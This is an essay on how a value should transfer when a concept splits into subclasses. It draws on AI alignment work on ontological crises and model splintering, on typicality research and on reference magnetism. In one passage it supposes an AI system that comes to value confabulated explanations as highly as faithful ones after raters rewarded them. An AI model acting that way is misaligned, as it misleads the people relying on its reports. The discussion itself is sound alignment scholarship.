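# Which subclass should keep a value when its concept splits: typicality, naturalness and causal history

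## What happens to a value when its concept splits

A conceptual split occurs when two or more finer concepts replace a single concept and divide up what it covered. If a person or a machine valued things under the old concept, the new facts alone do not determine which of the finer concepts the value should now apply to.

An agent is any person or machine that acts towards goals. A concept here is a mental category that lets an agent recognise new cases and predict how they will behave. A value is the weight an agent gives to something when it chooses. Agents usually value things through concepts. For example, someone who cares about wild rivers cares about rivers they have never seen, because the concept covers those too. When a concept splits into finer concepts, those are its subclasses.

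Splits are common and mostly harmless. *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (2022), which is about programs that repair faulty logical theories, gives the example of "cup" dividing into "glass" and "mug". That split doesn't require anyone to change their values. The paper also revises a formal concept of "mum" so that every instance carries a label for the type of motherhood.

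Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment started by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents a harder case in *Rescuing the utility function*. The article describes people who value warmth for its own sake and count both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as warmth. They then learn that fire warms things by speeding up their particles, while peppers only set off the nerves that normally detect heat. If they had wanted warmth only to keep from freezing, that purpose would rule out peppers, which don't protect against frost. But because they value warmth for its own sake, they have no such purpose to help them choose between the two.

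### The heir rule

One answer gives the whole value to whichever subclass is most central to the old concept. That subclass is the heir, and the procedure is the heir rule. Let a concept C have the value v(C), and let it divide into subclasses C₁ to Cₖ. Each subclass Cᵢ gets a centrality score s(Cᵢ). Then:

- the heir is the subclass C_h with the highest score;
- the new value of C_h is v(C);
- every other subclass gets the value 0 or, in a more cautious version, has no settled value yet.

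The two versions of the last line lead an agent to act differently. An agent that sets the value of the losing subclasses to zero will give up any amount of them for a little more of the heir, while one that leaves their value unsettled has a reason to preserve them until it knows more. In both versions, the subclass with the highest score keeps the full value however small its lead, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same result as 0.99 and 0.01.

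The rule depends entirely on the score it uses, and the candidate scores fall into three families. Typicality scores measure how good an example of the old concept a subclass is, based on people's ratings or on its closeness to the prototype, a summary of the category's central tendency. Naturalness scores measure how far a subclass marks a real similarity among things. They come from the theory of reference, the relation between a word or concept and the things it is about. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, describes the underlying idea that expressions refer to especially natural properties at least partly because those properties are natural. Causal scores measure how far each subclass was responsible for the agent's having the concept. They also come from the theory of reference, specifically from a view that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke.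 On that view, as Ostertag (2025) summarises it, the name "Nixon" refers to Nixon because a historical chain links each use of the name to an event in which he received it.

Typicality, naturalness and causal history would probably all favour the fireplace in the case of warmth. Problems arise with concepts for which they favour different subclasses, or for which the highest-scoring subclass is not one anyone would want to keep.

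### The wider problem

A concept split is one case of a problem that Peter de Blanc described for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent may have a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in its model of the world. If it adopts a better model with different states, it cannot evaluate anything until it translates the function. De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The map can be probabilistic, and a search picks the one under which each model best simulates the other. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells but actually has five. The best map matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, so the agent still wanted to reach the right end. It mapped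 the new middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so both would have inherited value in proportion to their probability of mapping to the old goal cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and leaves open how humans solve the same problem.

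In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits de Blanc with the first definition and argues that it covers several problems of unequal difficulty. Some come from a change of context, and others from a change of granularity, where the new model describes the same environment in more or less detail. A split is a change of granularity, and it leaves the old value with too many candidate objects. This differs from the human example in LessWrong's wiki entry on *ontological crisis*, in which a believer loses faith and the old value loses its object.

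### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong formalised the step from one imperfect model to the next, and his formalism fits splits closely. A model M has three parts: a set F of features, such as colour or pressure; a set E of environments, the combinations of feature values to which the model applies; and a probability distribution Q, which the agent uses to infer some features from others. For example, the ideal gas law is a model that gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, and it holds under ordinary conditions.

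A second model M∗, with parts F∗, E∗ and Q∗, is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and improves on M in accuracy or simplicity, or at least does no worse. A map q takes new environments to old ones, and in the simplest cases it drops the added detail. If chemists move to a gas law with an extra term for the kind of molecule, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen become different environments, and q maps both to "a litre of gas". q must map at least one new environment to each old one, but it need not be defined for every new environment, because the refined model may cover situations that have no counterpart in the old model.

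Now let R be a reward function on the old model, a rule that scores environments by how good they are. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the new model such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every new environment e∗ on which q is defined. A new environment is worth exactly what its old counterpart was worth.

This condition rarely singles out one function. Armstrong's illustration, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a factory that sorts two sorts of object. Rubes are red cubes, smooth and dark; bleggs are blue eggs, furred and glowing. Suppose the old reward is the number of red objects. Once the agent tracks all four features, it can rewrite that reward as

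α·(red) + β·(smooth) + γ·(cube) + δ·(dark)

where each bracket stands for the number of objects with that feature and the four weights add up to 1. Every choice of weights reproduces the old reward, since so far each object has had all four features or none. The choice makes no practical difference while that remains true.

The choice between features begins to matter when they no longer occur together. Suppose every rube in the training environment contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, and the agent then encounters many vanadium rubes. It could keep counting red cubes, or it could count objects that contain palladium. Both functions match the old reward on everything in the training environment, but they disagree about vanadium rubes. Armstrong says that a refinement "splinters" a reward when the reward has several natural refactorings that disagree. Requiring the refactorings to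 be natural excludes contrived functions, such as one that counts every red object except a particular cube that arrived this morning. Without this requirement, any new object would splinter the reward. Armstrong describes naturalness as simplicity plus an approximate fit to R(q(e∗)), so splintering comes in degrees. Which refactorings count as natural can also depend on the order in which the agent makes its refinements.

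### Mixed splits and late splits

The rubes can split by metal in two ways. A split is *mixed* if both subclasses were present all along but the agent did not tell them apart. It is *late* if the agent had met only one subclass and the other appeared afterwards. The heir rule has a different status in each case.

Take the mixed split first, with palladium and vanadium rubes on the same conveyor belt from the first day. Forgetting the metal turns either one into a plain rube, so q sends both to the same old environment. If a rube used to be worth v, then

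R∗(palladium rube) = R(rube) = v, and R∗(vanadium rube) = R(rube) = v.

The same argument works for any number of subclasses. Strict refactoring gives each of them the full old value, so there is no need for a centrality score. A bin with seven palladium rubes and three vanadium ones was worth 10v before anybody looked inside. It is still worth 10v under refactoring, but if palladium is the heir, it is worth 7v under the version of the heir rule that sets the value of the other subclasses to zero.

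In a mixed split, the rule revises past valuations, so its defender has to explain why some of them were mistakes. A valuation can reasonably be called a mistake if it rested on a false belief. Arbital's essay on rescue describes someone who adopted the theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid is what makes warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person need not look for the nearest thing to it, and can go back to the feeling that came before the theory. Similarly, a person might hold that they prized "warm" peppers only because they took them to be like fires. But a low typicality score is no evidence of such a false belief, since someone may have known that peppers were odd examples of warmth and valued them anyway.

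The conflict shrinks when the excluded subclass is rare. If 2 per cent of rubes contain vanadium, counting only palladium rubes reproduces the old reward to within 2 per cent on a typical bin, which may pass as an approximate fit. Carbon provides a real example. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks whether a diamond maximizer, an imagined agent that turns as much matter as it can into diamond, should count carbon-14 as carbon once it discovers neutrons. Ordinary carbon has always included traces of carbon-14, so the split is mixed. Strict refactoring counts every atom of carbon-14, while an heir rule that favours the common isotope excludes it and barely changes the old totals. The exclusion matters more if the agent later finds or makes carbon-14 in bulk.

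In a late split the old reward constrains much less. If every old rube contained palladium, q is defined only for palladium rubes. The equation fixes their value at v and leaves the vanadium rube's value open, so counting only palladium rubes and counting both are each refactorings. (Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet whose "water" is a different substance, follows the same pattern.) A score that made the vanadium rube the heir would violate the equation, since objects that used to be worth v would become worth nothing. As long as the palladium rubes keep their value, the heir rule contradicts no earlier valuation, but it denies the vanadium rube a value that those valuations left undecided.

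An agent may not know which kind of split it faces. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an AI system that learned to value transparency when that meant giving clear explanations of its reasoning. The concept splits once systems can confabulate well, because a clear explanation may then be either a faithful report or an invention. If every explanation in training was faithful, the split is late, and the system can favour faithful explanations without contradicting anything it learned. If some were already inventions that the human raters liked, the split is mixed, and under a strict refactoring of the learned value the system would value fluent inventions as highly as faithful reports. Few people would accept that result, which supports having some rule that can overrule the training record. Centrality may be the wrong basis for that rule, however, because a score based on frequency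 would have favoured inventions if they had been more common in training.

### Precedents in AI alignment

No work on AI alignment appears to propose the heir rule itself. The nearest precedent is Arbital's essay on rescue, whose default is that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's role in the agent's values. In the case of the fireplace and the peppers, this default makes both kinds of warmth valuable, as strict refactoring does. The essay acknowledges that the discovery might change how people feel about one of them, and that it is then not obvious which kinds should inherit the value, but it offers no score for choosing.

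Arbital's entry on ontology identification calls the general task utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem with no candidate formula. It suggests separating out a formal part of the task, such as how to rebind the value to "at least C12", the common isotope of carbon, and how to identify and query the edge cases. This resembles the cautious version of the heir rule, in which the central subclass inherits the value and decisions about the rest are deferred. But the entry also gives a reason to distrust any mechanical choice. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would implicitly decide how much chimpanzees matter, a question to which people bring a very wide range of considerations.

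Armstrong prefers to have the agent respond to the ambiguity. When its reward splinters, it should ask humans for feedback or act more conservatively, with greater caution the more the reward splinters. On Armstrong's view, there may be no correct answer about which subclass should keep the value. Honour has already split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and other concepts. If happiness splits the same way, which pieces keep the name will be a matter of choice, although some choices are clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) continues this programme. It describes the aim as having an agent extend a value so that it stays valid in a new model of the world, but leaves open which subclass should keep the value.

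All three scores appear in this literature, but for other purposes. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a speculative account of how training might produce an AI that wants diamonds, conjectures that the trained system would steer towards prototypical diamonds without needing an exact definition. It gives no rule for splits. Arbital considers finding diamonds inside an AI's model by looking for a natural category, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts Kripke's causal chains to ask what the internal states of AI systems are about, but doesn't address what those systems should value. Psychologists developed typicality to explain how people categorise, and philosophers developed naturalness and causal history to explain what words refer to. The heir rule uses them for a new purpose, to choose which subclass should keep a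 value when its concept splits.

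## Choosing the most typical subclass

In its simplest form, the heir rule gives the old value to the subclass that is the best example of the old concept. The idea of a best example comes from experiments that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began in the early 1970s. Rosch argued that some members of many everyday categories are more typical than others. Many philosophers and psychologists had assumed that a category is defined by conditions that all its members meet equally. Most people accept both robins and ostriches as birds, but they consider robins better examples. Prototype theory explains such judgments by how closely each member resembles a summary of the whole category.

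As a selection procedure, the theory takes the members of a category and their features, gives each member a score, and ranks them.

### How psychologists measure typicality

The most direct method is to ask people. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) had 209 students rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, such as fruit, furniture and birds. The scale ran from 1, for items that fitted the student's idea of the category very well, to 7, for items that fitted very poorly or did not belong. The average ratings from two random halves of the students correlated at .97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top item a 1.

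An earlier study, from 1973, had collected ratings for six items in each of eight categories. Those ratings predicted how fast people could confirm sentences like "A robin is a bird". In the six categories that appeared in both studies, the shared items kept the same order whether raters saw only six items per category or the full list.

Most of the items in these studies were subclasses, such as chairs and sofas within furniture, so the heir rule can use the ratings as they stand. However, Rosch told the students that a typicality judgment has "nothing to do with how well you like the thing". The instructions gave the example that someone may prefer to own a Pekinese even though it is a less "doggy" dog than a retriever. The heir rule would use these ratings to decide what someone should value, even though Rosch had asked the raters to ignore their preferences.

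Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what makes an item typical. They asked 400 students to list the features of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories, with a minute and a half for each. Every feature received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its features:

F(i) = Σ n(a), summed over every feature a of item i,

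where n(a) is the number of items with feature a. An item scores highly if it has many features that are common in its category.

These scores correlated strongly with the typicality ratings, from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons. In four of the six categories, the students named only one feature that belonged to all 20 items, and in the other two they named none. But the most typical items had a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles, for example, shared 36 features, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure all members of a category share some essence because they think of the best examples, which do resemble one another. This gives the heir rule some support, because a person who came to value vehicles in general may well have had cars and trucks in mind, and not elevators.

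A correlation does not show that shared features cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories from letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. The letters M and Q each appear in five strings, H and B in four, P and L in three, X and F in two, and J and S in one. A string's score is the sum of these counts for its letters, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. Students made about half as many errors learning the two central strings of such categories as learning the two outer ones, and later recognised the central strings faster. When they ranked the six strings for typicality, with 6 as the best, the central pair averaged 5.0 and the outer pair 2.1. However, the two central strings both score 21, so they tie under the heir rule.

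Family resemblance does not explain every prototype. Rosch and Mervis note that with colours, shapes and facial expressions, the best examples may stand out before anyone has formed the category.

### Frequency and contrast

A split often produces only two subclasses. Family resemblance and distance to the mean then depend mostly on which subclass has more members.

Suppose a category has n members, and a fraction p of them belong to subclass A and the rest to subclass B. Each member of A has u features that no member of B has, and each member of B has u features that no member of A has. All their other features are common to both subclasses and add the same amount to every score. A feature found only in A has a weight of pn, and one found only in B has a weight of (1 − p)n. The difference between the scores is therefore

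F(A) − F(B) = u·p·n − u·(1 − p)·n = u·n·(2p − 1),

which is positive whenever A has more than half the members. Distance to the mean gives the same result. If the average members of A and B are a distance d apart, the mean of the whole category lies on the line between them, (1 − p)·d from A and p·d from B. The larger subclass is always closer.

A bare majority of members is therefore enough for a subclass to keep the value. Only members the agent has met count, since nobody can average over things they have never encountered. For someone who had eaten thousands of chili peppers and rarely sat by a fire, the peppers would keep the value attached to "warmth".

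Counting kinds instead of individuals does not solve the problem. With two kinds, each feature they share has a weight of 2 and each feature unique to one has a weight of 1, so the kind with more unique features would count as more typical. But Rosch and Mervis found that the number of features unique to an item had no significant relation to its typicality in any of their six categories.

Typicality also depends on what people contrast the category with. Pictures of chairs that shared more features with sofas, stools and cushions tended to receive worse typicality ratings (a correlation of −.67), and the effect was stronger for cars (−.86). Rosch and Mervis then tested this with letter strings that all had the same family resemblance score. Students who learned them alongside a category with no letters in common ranked them about equally. When another group learned the same strings alongside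 a category that shared letters with some of them, the strings with the least overlap averaged 5.3 out of 6 and those with the most averaged 1.8. Under the heir rule, learning about a neighbouring category could therefore move a value from one subclass to another.

### Averages and stored instances

In exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, people store individual instances instead of a summary and judge a new case by its total similarity to those instances. In most versions, similarity falls quickly with distance, so close matches count much more than distant ones.

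The most typical subclass can differ between the two theories. Suppose a walker values "hikes" and remembers eleven: five of 5 km, two of 10 km and four of 15 km. The walker then starts to distinguish short, medium and long hikes. The mean length is about 9.5 km. For the exemplar score, let the similarity between two hikes be 1 if they have the same length and halve with each kilometre of difference.

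| Subclass | Hikes remembered | Distance from the mean | Total similarity to all eleven hikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (5 km) | 5 | 4.5 km | 5.07 |
| Medium (10 km) | 2 | 0.5 km | 2.28 |
| Long (15 km) | 4 | 5.5 km | 4.07 |

The prototype test selects medium hikes, which the walker has hardly ever taken, and the exemplar test selects short ones. If similarity halves only every 20 km, medium hikes also win the exemplar test, by 9.57 to 9.51, so the result depends on the halving distance, which has nothing to do with what the walker likes about hiking.

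Experiments on typicality rarely distinguish between prototype and exemplar theories. Dieciuc and Folstein point out in *Typicality* (2018) that exemplar models also often predict that people will find it easier to categorise items close to the central tendency. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch calls talk of a prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments about how typical things are. She does not claim that the mind stores a prototype, and she accepts that people might learn those judgments by storing examples. Some evidence supports a position between the two theories. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (2015), Hampton and Passanisi describe work by Gert Storms and colleagues in which people seemed to classify a new food as a fruit because it resembled a particular fruit they knew, not because it had the features of fruit in general. If people store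 a broad concept as a set of familiar subclasses, they may already value several of them separately, in which case a split would leave no single value to assign to one subclass.

### Spreading a property from the centre

The best evidence that typical members have a special role comes from research on category-based induction, the study of how people extend a property from some members of a category to others. In 1975 the psychologist Lance Rips told participants that one species on an isolated island had caught a new disease, and asked them to estimate what proportion of each other species would have it. Their estimates were higher when the disease had started in a typical species, such as robins, than in an atypical one. Estimates were also higher for species that resembled the infected one, but the typicality of the species being judged had no independent effect.

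Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed a model of such inferences in 1990. The strength of an argument from one kind to another is

α·(similarity) + (1 − α)·(coverage),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Similarity is the resemblance between the two kinds. Coverage is how well the first kind represents the smallest familiar category that contains both, which the model measures by its average similarity to that category's members. Many birds resemble robins and few resemble penguins, so robins have better coverage. That is why a fact about robins supports a conclusion about penguins more strongly than the reverse, even though the two are equally similar in both directions.

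These results support extending a property from typical members of a category to the others. If people learn that robins have a trait, they take this as a reason to think that other birds have it too. If being worth protecting worked the same way, learning that robins are worth protecting would be a reason to protect other birds. Under the heir rule, by contrast, only the most typical subclass keeps the value. The other subclasses are excluded for being atypical, but Rips found that the typicality of the species that might catch the disease had no separate effect, so his results offer little support for excluding them.

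A defender could reply that a split reveals a difference between the subclasses, and that people project properties less readily between things they know to be different. This is true, but it suggests a gradual reduction:

v(Cᵢ) = v(C)·sim(Cᵢ, C_h),

where sim is the similarity of each subclass to the central one, from 0 to 1. The heir rule is the extreme case in which every subclass except the heir has a similarity of 0. Strict refactoring is the case in which they all have a similarity of 1. Nothing in the induction experiments points to the first extreme.

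Osherson and colleagues also found that varied evidence supports broader conclusions. A property that hippos share with hamsters seems more likely to hold for all mammals than one that hippos share with rhinos. By the same reasoning, someone who has valued both fires and peppers gives better evidence of valuing warmth in general than someone who has valued fires and stoves. The atypical case is then evidence of the value's scope, and the heir rule discards it. The analogy is limited because these experiments concern diseases and body chemistry, which biological relatives may share for reasons that may not apply to value.

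### Typicality without membership

A member can be less typical of its category without belonging to it less fully, which makes typicality a weaker guide to inheritance. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested categories that have exact definitions, including odd and even numbers. People rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, even when they had also said that a number is either odd or not.

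Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, cite this work for the similar case of prime numbers, where 7 seems a better example than 2, although the definition decides which numbers are prime. (In their own experiments, people apply two criteria to the Twin Earth liquid and call it water in one sense but not in another.) People can also find something fairly typical of a category they don't put it in. Hampton and Passanisi report that people rate bats as moderately typical of birds but very rarely classify them as birds, and they report a similar pattern for dolphins and whales with fish.

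Suppose a club wants an odd number of voters so that votes cannot end in a tie. If its members start to distinguish small odd numbers from large ones, choosing the most typical subclass would keep the value only for the small ones, but 447 voters avoid ties as well as three do. Avoiding ties depends on the definition of an odd number, so every subclass that meets the definition should keep the value.

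Without a definition, the consequences can be worse. A list of the features of people would probably include talking, walking and making plans. If the concept "person" split into adults and newborn babies, adults would have more of these features and would keep the value. The version of the heir rule that sets the value of the other subclasses to zero would then give newborns no value. Few people would accept this, and those who rate babies as less typical people do not care less about them for that reason.

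Prototype theorists can answer Armstrong and colleagues within the theory of concepts. People may know a definition and also have a sense of which examples are good ones, which they use for quick recognition. On this account, the ratings are still evidence about recognition, but they do not determine what the concept covers.

### Modified subclasses

In 2007 Andrew Connolly and colleagues asked people how likely various sentences were to be true. People were more confident that ducks have webbed feet than that baby ducks do, and less confident still about baby Peruvian ducks. The researchers concluded that people do not assume by default that a subclass has the typical features of its category.

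Martin Jönsson and James Hampton found a stranger version of this in 2006. People were more willing to accept that all sofas have backrests than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do, even though the first statement implies the second. Jönsson and Hampton called this error the inverse conjunction fallacy.

These findings fit the heir rule only in that an unusual subclass inherits less. People's confidence also fell slightly for ducks with a typical description, such as "quacking ducks", so even a typical subclass did not inherit in full. And people still thought that baby Peruvian ducks probably have webbed feet, whereas the heir rule leaves an unusual subclass with nothing.

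In a later study (2012), Jönsson and Hampton replicated the duck effect and defended a weaker form of inheritance. The more likely people found a sentence about the whole category, the more likely they tended to find it about the subclass. Some participants said they were less confident about the subclass because of what they knew about it, and others because they thought nobody would mention an unusual detail unless it mattered. Both can be sensible reasons to doubt a factual claim. Applied to values, they would justify checking whether the difference matters before extending the full value to an unusual subclass, which is closer to the cautious version of the heir rule.

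### How far raters agree

The near-perfect agreement in Rosch's data is between averages. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared individuals in 1987 and found much less agreement, and Hampton and Passanisi later obtained similar results from students in Sicily. After exclusions, 20 students rated the typicality of 12 items in each of six categories twice, two weeks apart.

| Correlation between typicality ratings | Barsalou (1987) | Sicilian students (2015) |
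|---|---|---|
| Same person on two occasions | about .8 | .62 |
| Two different people | .3 to .6 | .37 |

Barsalou nevertheless found that group averages had a reliability above .90. Averages are more stable because individual differences cancel out. If two raters correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of n raters should correlate at

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 students. For the two halves' average ratings to correlate at .97, the average correlation between two individual students' ratings need only be about .24. Rosch's and Barsalou's figures are therefore compatible, and the .97 is little evidence that any two people have the same prototype.

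The heir rule therefore needs to specify whose ratings to use. A value usually belongs to one person, who may rank the subclasses differently from the population average. That person's own ratings are the better choice, but they change somewhat within two weeks, so the rule could pick a different subclass each time if the top ratings are close. Language models would add another source of disagreement, because Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found only weak correlations between most models' internal vectors and human typicality ratings.

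The figures probably understate agreement about the clearest examples, because Hampton and Passanisi chose items of middling typicality, where individual differences are easiest to find. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students disagreed with one another and changed their minds mainly about items of middling typicality. This gives some support to the cautious version of the heir rule, but less when a split produces two subclasses that are both clear cases.

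Hampton and Passanisi's main result is another problem for choosing the most typical subclass. They also asked the students how important various features were for deciding whether something belonged to a category. If people judge typicality by the features they consider important, two people with similar typicality ratings should also give similar importance ratings. But these two kinds of similarity correlated at only .07, no higher than the .09 found between unrelated categories. Two people can therefore choose the same subclass to keep a value while disagreeing about what makes something a member of the category. And if we can't tell from typicality ratings which features a person uses to define a category, we probably can't tell which features that person values in it either.

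### Context and ideals

Ratings also change with the situation. Rosch observed in 1978 that people asked for the most typical African animal will give a different answer from people asked for the most typical American pet. In 1984 Barsalou and Daniel Sewell had American students rate the same categories from different points of view, such as that of a business person or a hippie. Students agreed with others who took the same point of view but agreed little with those who took a different one.

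Barsalou's 1985 work on ideals bears most directly on values. An ideal is a feature that helps members of a category serve a goal. For "foods to eat on a diet", the ideal is zero calories, and people rate a food as more typical the fewer calories it has. In goal-based categories like this one, Barsalou found that typicality depended on ideals and on how often people had encountered an item as a member of the category, not on how close the item was to the category's central tendency, or average member. In ordinary categories such as birds, central tendency mattered more, although ideals had some influence.

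The heir rule may give good results with such categories. If "diet foods" split into low-calorie foods and foods that people merely eat while dieting, the low-calorie foods would be more typical and would also serve the goal better. But the goal would already have determined the typicality ratings, so an agent that knows its goal could judge the subclasses by it directly, without the ratings.

Other researchers found typicality harder to shift. Dieciuc and Folstein cite a study by Kim and Murphy (2011), in which taking a different perspective changed people's judgments of ideals but not of typicality. They also describe brain scans by Iordan and colleagues (2016), who averaged the activity patterns for pictures in each of eight categories. Typical pictures produced patterns closer to their category's average than atypical ones. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge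 of concepts, lose the atypical members first. They may not recognise a penguin as a bird, and they may draw a camel without its hump.

Dieciuc and Folstein reconcile the two bodies of evidence by distinguishing two kinds of typicality. Structural typicality reflects which features go together in a person's experience, as recorded in long-term memory, and it changes slowly. Functional typicality reflects how well an item fits the task at hand, so it can change from moment to moment. A rule for choosing which subclass keeps the value could use either kind. Structural typicality gives a fairly stable answer, but the answer depends on how often the person has met each subclass, not on why they cared about any of them. Functional typicality takes purposes into account, but it gives no answer when people value something for its own sake, as they do warmth.

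## Choosing the most natural subclass

Under a naturalness test, the value stays with the subclass whose members share the deepest real similarity, regardless of how many of them the agent has met or how people rate them. Suppose the people of a mining town use "gold" for two shiny yellow minerals, and nine out of ten of their nuggets are pyrite, or fool's gold. When they learn to tell the two apart, a naturalness test would assign the old value to gold, because an element has a simpler definition than a compound of iron and sulphur, while a test based on frequency would assign it to pyrite.

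The test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who suggested in the 1980s that naturalness helps determine what words refer to. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism.

### Why usage leaves reference open

Lewis was an interpretationist about language. Interpretationists start from how a community uses whole sentences and look for the assignment of referents to words that best accounts for that use. On this view, a word refers to whatever the best assignment gives it.

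The difficulty is that many assignments account for the same use. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) gives an example in which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. Every predicate changes to compensate. "Runs" now applies to the Taj Mahal if Billy runs, to Billy if the Taj Mahal runs, and to everything else as before. "Billy runs" therefore keeps its truth value.

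The trick works for any reshuffling of objects. Let φ be a permutation, a function that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. If a name used to refer to a, let it refer to φ(a). If a predicate used to apply to the members of a set S, let it apply to their images, φ(S). Then

φ(a) is in φ(S) exactly when a is in S,

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so do the longer sentences that people build from them with words like "not" and "every". This is the permutation argument, which Hilary Putnam popularised. It implies that "London" might as well refer to Sydney.

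One response is to add a constraint, for instance that a word must refer to something that causes people to use it. Putnam replied, as Sider (2022) explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, that any such constraint is "just more theory", another sentence whose words a permutation can reinterpret. Lewis answered that the constraint is a condition the correct interpretation must satisfy, not another sentence to be interpreted.

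A concept split raises a milder form of the same problem, since nobody has to rule out Sydney as the referent of "gold". The mining town's past use of the word fits two sensible candidates, so something other than past use has to decide between them.

### Fit and definition length

Lewis proposed in 1984 that correct interpretations "strike the best balance" between making speakers' theories true and giving their words natural referents. He held that a few properties are perfectly natural and that fundamental physics is the best guide to them. Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. One way to write the balance is

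score(I) = fit(I) − λ·Σ L(I(w)), summed over every word w,

where I is an interpretation, I(w) is the referent it gives to w, L is the length of the shortest definition of that referent, and λ is a positive weight. The idea of adding up the lengths comes from Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*.

Permuted interpretations fit usage as well as the ordinary one, but their predicates take longer to define. If the ordinary definition of "runs" takes n symbols, the only known definition of its permuted counterpart takes at least n + 1, because it also has to include the permutation.

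When a concept splits into subclasses a and b, the terms for all the other words cancel out. Subclass a wins if

fit(a) − fit(b) > λ·(L(a) − L(b)).

The result depends on the basic vocabulary, the measure of length and the weight.

The basic vocabulary contains words for the perfectly natural properties and logical words such as "and" and "not". Lewis had to restrict it because anyone can shorten a definition by inventing a word. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green before some time t and blue afterwards:

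grue = (green and before t) or (blue and not before t).

This definition has four connectives. But let "bleen" mean blue before t and green afterwards. A speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" then needs four connectives to define green:

green = (grue and before t) or (bleen and not before t).

Length alone therefore cannot show that green is more natural than grue. The choice of basic words has already settled the matter.

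Williams measures length simply by counting connectives, so "has positive charge and a mass of 1 kg" has a length of 1 if both parts are basic. Another option is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the description. Any measure must give numbers that can be added across words. Suppose there are three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human", and we know only how their referents rank in naturalness for each word. Interpretation A may have more natural referents than B for two words, B than C for two, and C than A for two, so none is the most natural overall. A ranking is enough when a single concept splits and usage is tied, but the rule needs numbers again if usage favours one subclass and naturalness the other.

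The weight λ determines how far naturalness can override usage, but Lewis gave no value for it. If λ is very small, naturalness only breaks ties, while a large λ lets it override almost any usage. Chalmers gives an extreme case, which he attributes to John Hawthorne, where "Europe" refers to a neat rectangle and nearly everyone is wrong about Europe's borders.

### When the whole concept is the most natural

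The inequality compares the subclasses only with each other, but the old concept may be more natural than any of them. Arbital's question about whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14 is an example. Carbon is the element with six protons. The definition of carbon-12 adds six neutrons, and the definition of carbon-14 adds eight. The isotopes tie because their definitions are equally long, but both definitions are longer than carbon's.

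The same holds whenever the shortest definition of a subclass consists of the old concept C and a distinguishing feature D:

L(C and D) = L(C) + L(D) + 1 > L(C).

If the old concept is also a candidate, naturalness leaves the value with it, as strict refactoring does. The mining town is different because its old concept, "gold or pyrite", takes longer to define than either mineral. Naturalness therefore supports giving the value to a single subclass only when the old concept grouped things that share no short definition.

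Whether warmth is such a concept depends on the basic vocabulary. The heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper have little in common in terms of physics, but both activate the nerves that detect heat, so a single physiological condition covers them both.

### Newton's "mass"

Special relativity split the concept of mass. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass also includes the energy of its motion:

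m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed relative to the observer and c is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 km per second, the two differ by five parts in a billion. No measurement in Newton's time could have distinguished them.

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), argued that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass, because nothing made it refer to one instead of the other. Newtonian physics says that a body has the same mass for every observer, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. On Field's view, "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true because it is true on either reading, but the two principles have no settled truth value because each is true on one reading and false on the other.

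A magnetist accepts that usage is tied, and infers that any positive λ decides the case. Rest mass is more natural because it doesn't vary with the observer and has a shorter definition than relativistic mass, which also involves speed. On this view, Newton meant rest mass and was wrong about momentum. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, treats simultaneity the same way. People before Einstein were talking about simultaneity, but falsely believed that it was the same for everyone. The alternative is to interpret them as saying true things about a contrived, uninteresting property.

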